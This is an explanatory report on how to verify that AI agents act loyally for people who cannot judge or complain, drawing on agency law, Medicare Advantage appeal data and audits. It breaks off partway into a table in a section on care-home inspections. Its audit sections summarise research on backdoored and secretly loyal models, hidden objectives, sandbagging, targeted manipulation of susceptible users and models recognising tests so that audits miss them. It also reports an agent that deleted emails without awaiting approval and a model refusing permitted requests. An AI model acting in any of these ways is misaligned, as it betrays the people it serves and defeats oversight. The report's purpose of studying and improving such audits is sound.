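# Verifying the loyalty of AI agents that serve people who cannot judge or complain

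## What oversight loses when the person served cannot judge or complain

Verifying an agent's loyalty means checking that someone who acts for another person does so in that person's interest. The person served does most of this checking. Clients question their lawyers' bills, for example, and customers leave firms that cheat them. AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, have begun to act for people too, and some of the people they might serve can't question their work or leave, such as young children, adults who have lost mental capacity, and people not yet born. The subject has no settled name. It draws on agency law, the regulation of care, research into hidden goals in AI models, and the economics of contract failure, which is the breakdown of markets where buyers can't judge what they bought.

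For example, a son might subscribe to an AI agent to manage the care of his 84-year-old mother, who has advanced dementia and lives at home. The agent would book her physiotherapist, order her medicines, schedule her carers, pay the bills and send him a summary every Sunday. The mother is the beneficiary. The son is the appointing party, because he chose the agent and instructs it, and the company that runs it is the provider. A verifier is anyone other than the mother who checks on the agent, using signals such as a complaint, a test result or an injury rate.

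An 84-year-old woman whose mind is fine can compare the same agent with the one her neighbour uses. If a carer fails to turn up, she can complain, which tells the provider something it may not have known. If nothing improves, she can cancel her subscription. If she has lost money, she can sue, and a court can then force the company to open its records. She can do all this without understanding how the agent works. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted them without waiting. She caught it because she remembered her instruction and could look in her inbox. The woman with dementia could not catch such an error this way, because she remembers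 no instruction and has no inbox.

### One cancelled appointment, four explanations

Suppose the agent stops the woman's physiotherapy, and the Sunday summary reads "physiotherapy concluded". Her son won't learn from that line that she now spends more of the day in her chair.

Perhaps the agent stopped the sessions for her sake, because they frightened her and the physiotherapist had recorded no gain in three months. That would be **loyalty**, which means acting for the beneficiary's interests and not for those of the provider, the appointing party or the agent itself.

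Perhaps the clinic sent a renewal form and the agent never dealt with it. This would be **neglect**, which means failing to do what the role requires for the beneficiary, without serving a rival interest.

Suppose instead that the provider earns a referral fee from a home-care firm, and the agent moved the physiotherapy money into that firm's visits. That would be **betrayal**, which means serving a rival interest at the beneficiary's expense. The rival could also be a son who expects to inherit whatever his mother doesn't spend and who has told the agent to keep costs down.

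The agent may instead have misread a discharge letter and treated the course of therapy as complete, which is incompetence. Incompetence can overlap with neglect, since an agent that never double-checks its reading of medical letters is arguably neglectful, but the difference matters for the remedy. A more capable model should misread fewer letters, but it will not be any less disloyal, and it may be better at writing summaries that satisfy the son.

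A verifier who sees thousands of cancellations may be able to tell misreading, neglect and betrayal apart. Misread letters should lead to too much therapy about as often as too little, whereas betrayal produces errors that favor whoever profits. Neglect also produces lopsided errors, toward whatever takes no effort, so the direction of the errors is only a clue. A family with one mother sees too few cases to have even that clue.

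### The duty of loyalty, and whom it takes for granted

In the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and doctors have a similar ethical responsibility to patients. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client's case. The lawyer has breached the duty even if the client loses nothing. This is useful for people who can't complain, because a verifier can establish a breach without first finding an injured client who knows about the injury.

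The duty does not carry over to AI agents by itself. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and software has no assets with which to pay a judgment. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that courts would impose the duty on the companies behind the software, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent's actions. They therefore want Congress to impose it on developers and deployers by statute, only within the scope of what the user has delegated, and first in fields such as healthcare and finance. They propose four obligations:

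- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
- They would use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more.
- They would get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

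A bill in Congress would address part of this problem. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), in its draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, proposed a right for users of large online platforms to appoint a "custodial user agent". The agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions. No contract or consent could waive these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would enforce them. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that reviewed the bill as introduced, reports that it keeps the non-waivable duties.

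These proposals are sensible for someone buying a plane ticket, but most of them depend on the user doing things that the woman with dementia cannot do. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves say that disclosure works only for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go. Consent needs someone able to give it. Warner's draft lets a user revoke the agent's authority and requires the agent to hand over its records "upon request", but the user has to want to revoke that authority, and someone has to request the records. The draft also lets the user order records deleted, which protects privacy but could also help a son hide wrongdoing. Complaints may come from a user, a platform or an agent, so a visiting nurse could not file one.

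More basically, the mother may not be the user. The draft doesn't define "user" or provide for guardians. If her son opened the account, on a natural reading the agent owes its loyalty to him and is bound by his "reasonable expectations". It could then comply fully with the draft while helping him cut back her care.

The draft's most valuable clauses for people who can't complain are probably those on regular assessment. The FTC must regularly assess compliance whether or not anyone has complained, and independent certifiers would carry out periodic assessments of their own. But providers may register by self-attestation, and certification creates a presumption of compliance that somebody would have to rebut. A certifier may not draw most of its revenue from any single provider, but it could draw all of it from ten providers. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a plain-language summary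 from Senator Mark Warner's office, allows that agents might earn money from affiliate links, so long as they have not put their own interests above the consumer's. The referral fee in the physiotherapy case is this kind of payment, and a verifier would have to examine how the agent made its decision to know whether it met that condition.

Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because breaches of this kind are invisible to the user by design and usually small. They would also have companies report harmful incidents to the FTC. This reporting would not depend on the user, but it would depend on the company to notice and admit its own disloyalty.

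### What silence is worth

How much a verifier loses when the beneficiary cannot complain depends on the likelihood ratio of a signal: how many times likelier the signal is if the agent is disloyal than if it is loyal. A ratio of 1 tells the verifier nothing. Above 1 the signal counts against the agent, and below 1 in its favour. The rule for using it is

odds of disloyalty after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio.

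Suppose that 5% of agents are disloyal, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 19. Suppose that 99% of clients with loyal agents stay silent, the other 1% being people who complain about everything. The verifier hears nothing from a particular client. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

If the clients are capable, perhaps 40% of those an agent betrays stay silent, because they never find out or don't bother to complain. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.40, and the estimated chance of disloyalty falls from 5% to about 2.1%. If the clients have advanced dementia, perhaps 98% of the betrayed stay silent. The ratio is then 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, and the estimate falls only to about 4.95%. The complaints file looks equally clean in both cases, but the verifier learns almost nothing from it in the second.

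Complaints also become weaker evidence. A complaint from the capable group has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.01, or 60, and raises the estimate to about 76%. In the dementia group the ratio is 0.02 / 0.01, or 2, and the estimate rises to only 9.5%. If confusion also leads 2% of clients with loyal agents to complain, the ratio falls to exactly 1, and a manager who ignores the complaint is reasoning correctly from the numbers, even though some of those complaints are true.

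Waiting longer for a complaint helps less when the client is unlikely to make one. If each month were independent of the others, three months without a complaint from a capable client would lower the estimate to about 0.35%, while twelve from the woman with dementia would lower it only to about 4.5%. Her figure should be higher still, because whatever keeps her from complaining one month is still there the next.

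Her son visits and could complain on her behalf. If he would notice and report half of the betrayals that she lets pass, the share that goes unreported drops from 98% to 49%, and silence brings the estimate to about 2.5%, nearly as good as with a capable client. Much real protection works this way. But he knows her condition largely from the Sunday summary, which the agent writes, so a disloyal agent can push his chance of noticing back toward zero. His own reports about how she is doing are also proxy reports and contain errors.

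### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Data from American health insurance show how often people object. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it under contract, called Medicare Advantage. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need their insurer's approval before certain kinds of care, a step called prior authorization. When the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can appeal.

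Patients and doctors appeal few of the refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issue. Insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It covers 19 insurers, which account for about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term-care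 clinicians. In June 2024 these insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed themselves in 95% of the appeals.

The data neither support the conclusion that 95% of the denials were wrong nor rule it out. Let *a* be the share of denials that someone appeals and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. If we treat overturned denials as wrong and upheld ones as right, then a share *ar* of all denials was wrong and a share *a*(1 − *r*) was right. We don't know how many of the remaining 1 − *a* were wrong. The total share wrongly denied therefore lies between *ar*, if every unappealed denial was correct, and *ar* + (1 − *a*), if every one was wrong.

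| Denials | Appealed (*a*) | Overturned (*r*) | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| All prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

For 2024 as a whole, that means between about 380,000 and 4 million wrong denials. The distance between the bounds is 1 − *a*, which does not depend on *r*. The overturn rate, the figure reported in headlines, therefore does not narrow the range. Narrowing it would take more appeals or some other way of examining the cases that nobody appealed.

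Assumptions about who appeals could narrow the range, but they point in opposite directions. Doctors may appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials sounder than the appealed ones. But the sickest and most confused patients may be the least likely to appeal, so the unappealed denials may include some of the worst mistakes. The bounds are also uncertain. KFF notes that an overturned denial may only mean that the first request lacked some documents, which would pull the lower bound down. The insurer decides the first appeal itself, so a denial that it upholds might still be wrong, though an independent body then reviews it automatically.

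KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that six of the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed standard denials in 2025. These newer data don't help determine the width of the range, which depends on the number of appeals. Federal rules required insurers to post the percentage overturned but made reporting the number of appeals optional.

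HHS OIG also found that insurers refused skilled nursing to people already living in nursing homes 40% of the time, against 11% for everyone else. There may be an innocent reason, such as residents already having some nursing care, and the inspector general asked the agency that runs Medicare to find out. Nursing home residents are also generally the members least able to contest a refusal, so oversight should rely on appeals least in their cases.

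The estate of a patient named Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict (*First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2024). The algorithm compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these predictions override doctors, told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and knew the model had a 90% error rate. They also allege that UnitedHealth kept using the model because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that it would "bank on the patients' impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources".

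UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict for coverage decisions and says the suit has no merit, Healthcare Dive reported. The plaintiffs' 90% figure is an allegation "upon information and belief" about how often denials are overturned on appeal, presented as an error rate. Their 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. With these two numbers, the formula gives a share of wrong denials anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. Official data give some support to the general picture but don't support the 0.2%. naviHealth handled half of the skilled-nursing requests that HHS OIG reviewed and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for requests that insurers handled themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These data don't show what part an algorithm played.

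The suit also shows how slowly objection works for people in poor health. It began in November 2023. In February 2025, the judge let part of it go forward, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Hilton reports in *Minnesota judge* that he allowed the claim for breach of contract and dismissed the negligence and consumer-protection claims. The court did not order UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors until March 2026, according to Law360. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), from August 2026, lists estates in place of three plaintiffs who were suing in their own names in 2024, and estates now represent five of the eight plaintiffs.

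Medicare Advantage is a useful model for AI agents mainly because the signal comes from the people being served, and the party under suspicion can influence how often they send it. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary, and that it restarted reviews of patients who had won appeals. Either practice, if it happened, would lower *a*. Journalists at STAT, a health news outlet on which the complaint relies heavily, exposed the pattern, and later so did an inspector general who could demand data across insurers.

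AI agents differ from insurers in other ways, most of which make the agents look worse. Patients know that an insurer pays for care and has costs to control, and most of them have a doctor on their side. Most importantly, an insurer's denial produces a letter and a database entry, so researchers can at least count 4.1 million denials. An agent that never books the physiotherapist issues no denial, and there is no list of what it failed to do. Without such a list, a verifier can't compute even a useless range.

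Where a list does exist, the problem is fairly easy to fix, and nobody has to complain. If reviewers judged 400 randomly chosen unappealed skilled-nursing denials on their merits, they would know the error rate among unappealed denials to within about 5 percentage points, and the 82-point gap in the first row of the table would shrink to about 8 points. The reviewers would still depend on medical records that other people wrote, and if they were reviewing an AI agent's decisions, the agent may have written some of the records itself.

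### The child, the adult and the person not yet born

The three kinds of beneficiary are silent for different reasons, and each leaves the verifier something different to work with.

A child who has an AI tutor at four can say at eighteen whether it served her well, and her verdict might be strong evidence. But by then the provider may have replaced the model many times. The tutor has also helped shape how she thinks, so her gratitude would be weaker evidence of good service than it seems.

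An adult with dementia will probably never be able to judge how the agent served her, but she had decades to say what she wanted. Her earlier wishes, written or remembered, give a verifier a standard to hold the agent to, but they don't show whether the agent met it. They can also be out of date. A woman who once insisted on staying at home may now be frightened there, and a disloyal agent can cite either her earlier wish or her present fear, whichever suits it.

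People not yet born have expressed no wishes. By the time they can judge, today's verifiers will be dead, so future people can't reward or punish anyone now in charge. A verifier acting for them has to rely entirely on signals from other people about consequences that mostly haven't happened yet.

### Personal AI representatives and gradual disempowerment

Verifying loyalty would matter more if everyone had a personal AI representative, a popular proposal for the long run. It is meant to counter gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI systems take over the roles that gave them influence. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks such representatives would help only at the margin. Companies and states would have them too, probably running on more computing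 power, and theirs could coordinate while those of private citizens pursued millions of different aims. He concludes that people would also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

Kulveit assumes for the sake of argument that each representative is aligned with its owner. That is a bold assumption for a capable adult, though she would have some chance of noticing if it were false. For children and people with dementia, nobody would be well placed to notice, and people not yet born could not appoint a representative at all. Kulveit illustrates the present balance by supposing that individual humans hold 60% of the agency in the world and that corporations and states hold the rest. If a representative secretly served its provider, it would still be counted in the 60%, and the person it represented would never correct the error.

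## Audits of the AI agent itself

A verifier who can learn nothing from the beneficiary can test the agent instead. An AI agent is in one respect much easier to test than a human carer, because anyone with access can run it on thousands of invented clients without harming anyone. The verifier can write scenarios and score the answers, pose as the beneficiary, or examine the model's internals and training data. These tests can work even if the woman with dementia notices nothing. But the agent may behave differently in a test than in her home, which would make the results misleading.

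### Scripted scenarios

Participants at an April 2025 Stanford Law School workshop suggested checking agents' loyalty through independent audits and through simulations sealed off from real accounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*. One of the speakers, Greenwood, later built a test of this kind, described in *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026). A model is given two documents as instructions, a contract listing the agent's duties and a file listing what the user has authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops. It then receives a request, and software scores its answer. There are 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Seven scorers apply fixed rules to check, for example, whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying something. A second language model then checks whether the whole answer matches a description of the right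 one.

Greenwood ran the test on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In each failure, the agent refused to do something it was allowed to do. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authorisation. Most car owners would look elsewhere. An agent that arranges care for a woman with dementia would be neglecting her if it refused things this readily, because she would go without whatever it refused to arrange.

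The test barely covers betrayal. Only three of the 47 scenarios contained a conflict of interest that the scorer could check. The agent passed all three, but with so few scenarios its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios also disclose the conflicts to the agent. In one sample scenario, the agent learns that it will earn a 3% commission on certain televisions and then has to recommend a television. The project shows roughly that a model behaves well when its instructions spell out its duties and somebody points out the temptation, but a provider that wanted the referral fee would write different instructions.

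An earlier version of the software recorded a pass on conflicts of interest for scenarios that contained no conflict. Greenwood found the error and changed those results to "not applicable". Counting them as passes was the same mistake as treating a lack of complaints as proof of good service. The perfect scores on confirmations (40 out of 40, and 7 out of 7) should also be read with caution, because an agent passes by including a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?", which protects only someone who can understand the question.

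Greenwood also notes that the scenarios don't test loyalty over a long relationship and are not a sample of real requests, and that nobody has measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. The agent was a bare model without the memory and tools of a real product. More work could fix most of these limits, but it is harder to say who should decide on the right answer. In Greenwood's test, the answer follows largely from what the user authorised. Benthall and Shekman (2023) say in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that the designer or auditor first has to identify the people to whom the system owes loyalty and assess their best interests. In the physiotherapy case, somebody would have to decide whether sessions that frighten the woman are still good for her, and the agent's score would depend on that person's opinion.

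### Testers who pose as children

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tests AI products by using them as a child would. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of AI toys, researchers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13 to talk to three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3), both asking set questions and playing freely. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including material on self-harm, drugs and risky dares or advice.

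In Common Sense Media's survey, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation concludes that the true rate is much higher, but it can't validly compare this share of parents with a share of outputs, drawn partly from questions about sensitive topics. Another 33% of parents were unsure, which is a better sign of how little they can see. Some parents of older children don't know there is anything to watch. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a Senate committee that about 7 in 10 teenagers use AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents know it.

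In 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer advocacy organisation, tested four AI toys marketed for ages 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that some discussed sexually explicit topics in depth or advised on where to find matches and knives. A plush bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025), and Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* quotes PIRG's worries about three toys in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. A test limited to one question and one answer would miss failures that emerge in longer conversations.

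Testers have used the same method on chatbots for older users. For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental-health laboratory tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers easily drew the companions into sexual role-play and that the companions routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers. In another round of tests, Common Sense Media used teenage accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that the chatbots missed warning signs of mental illness.

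Most of these findings are about unsafe content, which can come from carelessness. The evidence closest to betrayal concerns attachment. Common Sense Media found that the toys use bonding features, such as remembering conversations and presenting themselves as friends, and that some have a subscription fee or cap free use at 30 hours a month. In its survey, 56% of parents said they did not want a toy to be a companion. If a company builds a toy so that a five-year-old will miss it, and then charges to keep it talking, the company fairly plainly has a financial interest in the child's attachment. A tester can document these features in an afternoon but can't measure how they affect a child over a year.

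*How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the methods of the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm. Where possible, researchers open accounts as minors and leave the age protections on. They play characters ranging from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and they often repeat a prompt because the same model can answer it differently each time. The institute currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. It takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it says they have no control over the results. A major strength of the method is that it doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. The institute completes its evaluation whether or not the company responds, and any outsider who can pay for an account can run the same kind of test.

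FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, changed the bear after an internal safety audit, The National reported, so PIRG's results describe an earlier version. A later update to the model could bring back the old behaviour. The method also depends on adults guessing how a child would talk, although the institute draws on examples of real conversations between children. Posing as the woman with dementia would take far more work, because her agent deals with a household. The tester would have to invent months of appointments and medical letters, and a son who reads the Sunday summary. A tester cannot pose as a person who has not been born, but could set up decisions that trade the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

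### Agents that betray only some people

An agent can treat almost everyone well and still betray those who are easiest to betray. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen without anyone planning it. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

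These were small models by today's standards, and the users were simulated. But the mechanism matters for people who can't judge an agent's work, because most of them can still give feedback. A four-year-old can laugh and ask for more, and a man with dementia can tell a cheerful voice that everything is fine. If the provider trains the agent on such reactions, it treats them as approval, and the agent learns to produce them rather than do the work.

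Random testing is a poor way to find this behaviour. Suppose that an agent fails 10% of the time, and only with the 2% of users who are susceptible. A test with a randomly chosen user then has a 0.2% chance of producing a failure. If *p* is the chance of failure in each test, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Tester | Chance of failure per test (*p*) | Tests needed (*n*) |
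|---|---|---|
| Random user | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Poses as the susceptible group | 10% | 29 |
| Poses as the group but convinces the agent only half the time | 5% | 59 |

A set of 47 tests with random users, the size of Greenwood's, would have about a 9% chance of catching this agent.

Posing as the right group cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of about fifty, but only if the tester knows which group that is. If there were fifty candidate groups of equal size, running 29 tests for each would take 1,450 tests, hardly fewer than testing at random. Children and people with dementia are a good first guess because they are the least likely to report a betrayal, so an agent or provider that has learned what it can get away with would probably start with them.

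Researchers have since built selective models on purpose to see whether auditors can catch them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator rarely noticed this when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the models. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed the clue, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the weaker of the benchmark's two kinds of concealment training. Still, the tool partly solves the problem of the fifty groups, because an auditor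 can sometimes get the model to reveal which users it treats differently.

### Searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game at Anthropic to test whether auditors could discover a deliberately hidden goal. Chatbots often learn from a reward model, which scores answers roughly as a human rater would. One team gave a language model documents about quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained it to exploit these quirks and not to reveal that it was doing so. The finished model pursued high scores whether or not this helped the person asking, which counts as betrayal in this report because the model served a rival interest, the score.

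Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that could examine its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and its training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. That is plausible, but the only team without the data also lacked the weights, so the exercise can't separate the effects of the two.

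Researchers now use the game to test new methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a version built on Llama, an open model from Meta, and reports that standard techniques detect nothing in it. The paper's method trains the model to have a second, honest persona that the auditor can switch on. Other researchers have replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open tool that expands short written instructions into whole test conversations, elicited deception and other misconduct in tests of 14 leading models.

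AuditBench is the broadest test of how well such investigators do. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous rule. Using ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which gave the model many different opening texts to continue, raised this to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

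If loyal models always passed the audit, a clean result from the best tool would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.42, close to the 0.40 for one capable client's silence in the earlier invented example. For the models that are hardest to audit, the ratio would be about 0.78. Such an audit could therefore protect the woman with dementia about as much as being able to complain protects a capable neighbour, or much less if somebody has trained the agent well to hide its behaviour.

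Looking inside the models helped less than the 2025 game might suggest. On the easier targets, tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised success from about 40% to 47% on average, but on targets with stronger concealment they did slightly worse than plain conversation. One tool meant to make the models more honest led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planting these behaviours through narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed gradually would.

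An agent can also conceal neglect by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To a verifier, this looks like an honest mistake, such as misreading a discharge letter. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging. In the trial round, they had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors could not identify those two through conversation alone.

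Audits have had more encouraging results with models that were not trained to conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. If somebody carried out such an audit on an agent that openly favours its provider's partners, it would probably catch the agent.

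### Loyalty to a particular person

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, come closest to the case of a care agent that secretly serves someone else. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where the user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It almost never did so in other conversations, including those about other politicians.

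Auditors who questioned the models with fixed sets of prompts detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When they knew whom the model favoured, direct questions exposed the behaviour in 7% to 17% of attempts. Lamerton and Roger call detection low overall, and it stayed at or below about 3% on further models trained with a smaller share of tainted data. I think the figures for the main models are less discouraging than they look, since an auditor who detects the behaviour in one attempt out of ten will probably detect it several times in thirty.

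That matters for care agents because there are only a few others the agent could be serving: its provider, a firm that pays the provider, or the son. An auditor can name each in turn, whereas Lamerton and Roger point out that searching every combination of favoured person and triggering situation would be impractical. The comparison is imperfect because incitement to violence is easy to recognise, while a slight preference for one home-care firm looks like ordinary advice. The auditor would need many matched decisions to detect it.

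Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 randomly drawn training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was tainted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the three with the highest rating was, and one is enough to start an investigation. But this check, too, looked for extreme content, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could craft data that passes it.

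### When the agent recognises the test

All tests of behaviour assume that the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a problem for audits of care agents. These measurements are more than a year old and current models are considerably more capable, so the figures probably understate how well models now recognise tests.

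An agent's ability to recognise tests weakens an audit only if a disloyal agent behaves better when it recognises one. Suppose, as before, that 5% of agents are disloyal, that loyal agents always pass, and that a disloyal agent fails 10% of the time with susceptible users. If the agent recognises none of the tests, 29 clean tests in which the auditor poses as a susceptible user lower the chance that it is disloyal from 5% to about 0.25%. If a disloyal agent would recognise four tests in five, each independently of the others, and behave well in those, the chance falls only to about 2.8%. The auditor can make up for this by running 149 tests instead of 29.

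More tests add little if they share a style that lets the agent recognise them all. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent recognises the whole batch. Then 29 passed tests lower the estimate only to about 4.1%, and further tests in the same style can't bring it below 4.0%. The verifier learns little more from these results than from the fact that the woman with dementia hasn't complained. A failed test is still strong evidence, because an agent that misbehaves even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to behave better unobserved.

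Auditors can make their tests more realistic by adding background material, but the material can change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared automated auditors with and without such material. When the model Grok audited a DeepSeek model for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the average score was 6.78 without material and 8.27 with a real codebase. When GPT-5.6 audited a DeepSeek model for sycophancy, the codebase made almost no difference. For a care agent, the equivalent of a real codebase would be a real family's records, which an auditor could hardly use without somebody's consent.

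### Who gets to look

Common Sense Media and PIRG could test toys without permission because anyone can buy one, but examining a model's weights and training data requires the company's cooperation. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The companies could withdraw these promises. States have also begun to legislate, with a registry of AI auditors in California and an audit law in Illinois.

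An auditor with access only to the leading AI companies would still miss much of what matters to the woman with dementia. As Greenwood points out, a firm that sells an agent may build it on another company's model and add its own instructions, memory and payment systems. Even if the model is loyal, the firm could instruct it to prefer a home-care company that pays referral fees. An auditor would have to see those instructions, the firm's commercial contracts and a random sample of the agent's real decisions, and check the decisions where possible against records that the agent didn't write. The auditor should also arrive without notice, because a provider that knows the date can run a better-behaved version that week. Announced inspections of care homes have a similar problem.

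## Winterbourne View and Stafford Hospital: inspections that missed abuse and neglect

Winterbourne View was a 24-bed private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism. Most of its patients were there under the Mental Health Act, the English law on compulsory treatment. In 2011 a reporter for the BBC programme *Panorama* got a job there as a support worker. Over five weeks he secretly filmed colleagues tormenting, bullying and assaulting patients. The BBC broadcast the film on 31 May, and the hospital closed on 24 June.

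The police, the local council and the health regulators had been receiving warnings about Winterbourne View since 2008. In the official review, *Winterbourne View Hospital*, Flynn (2012) compared what each of them knew with what was in the hospital's files. She relied heavily on the agencies' accounts of themselves, though five former patients and 12 families also contributed.

The patients were the beneficiaries. The appointing parties were NHS bodies from several parts of England, which paid the provider, a company called Castlebeck, an average of £3,500 per patient per week. Many of the patients could speak and did complain, but almost nobody acted on what they said, so their complaints were little more useful for verification than silence.

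### Three years of warnings

The main signals between January 2008 and May 2011 were these:

| Signal | Number | Who produced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding alerts to the council | 40 | Mostly the hospital | Council staff treated each as a separate case |
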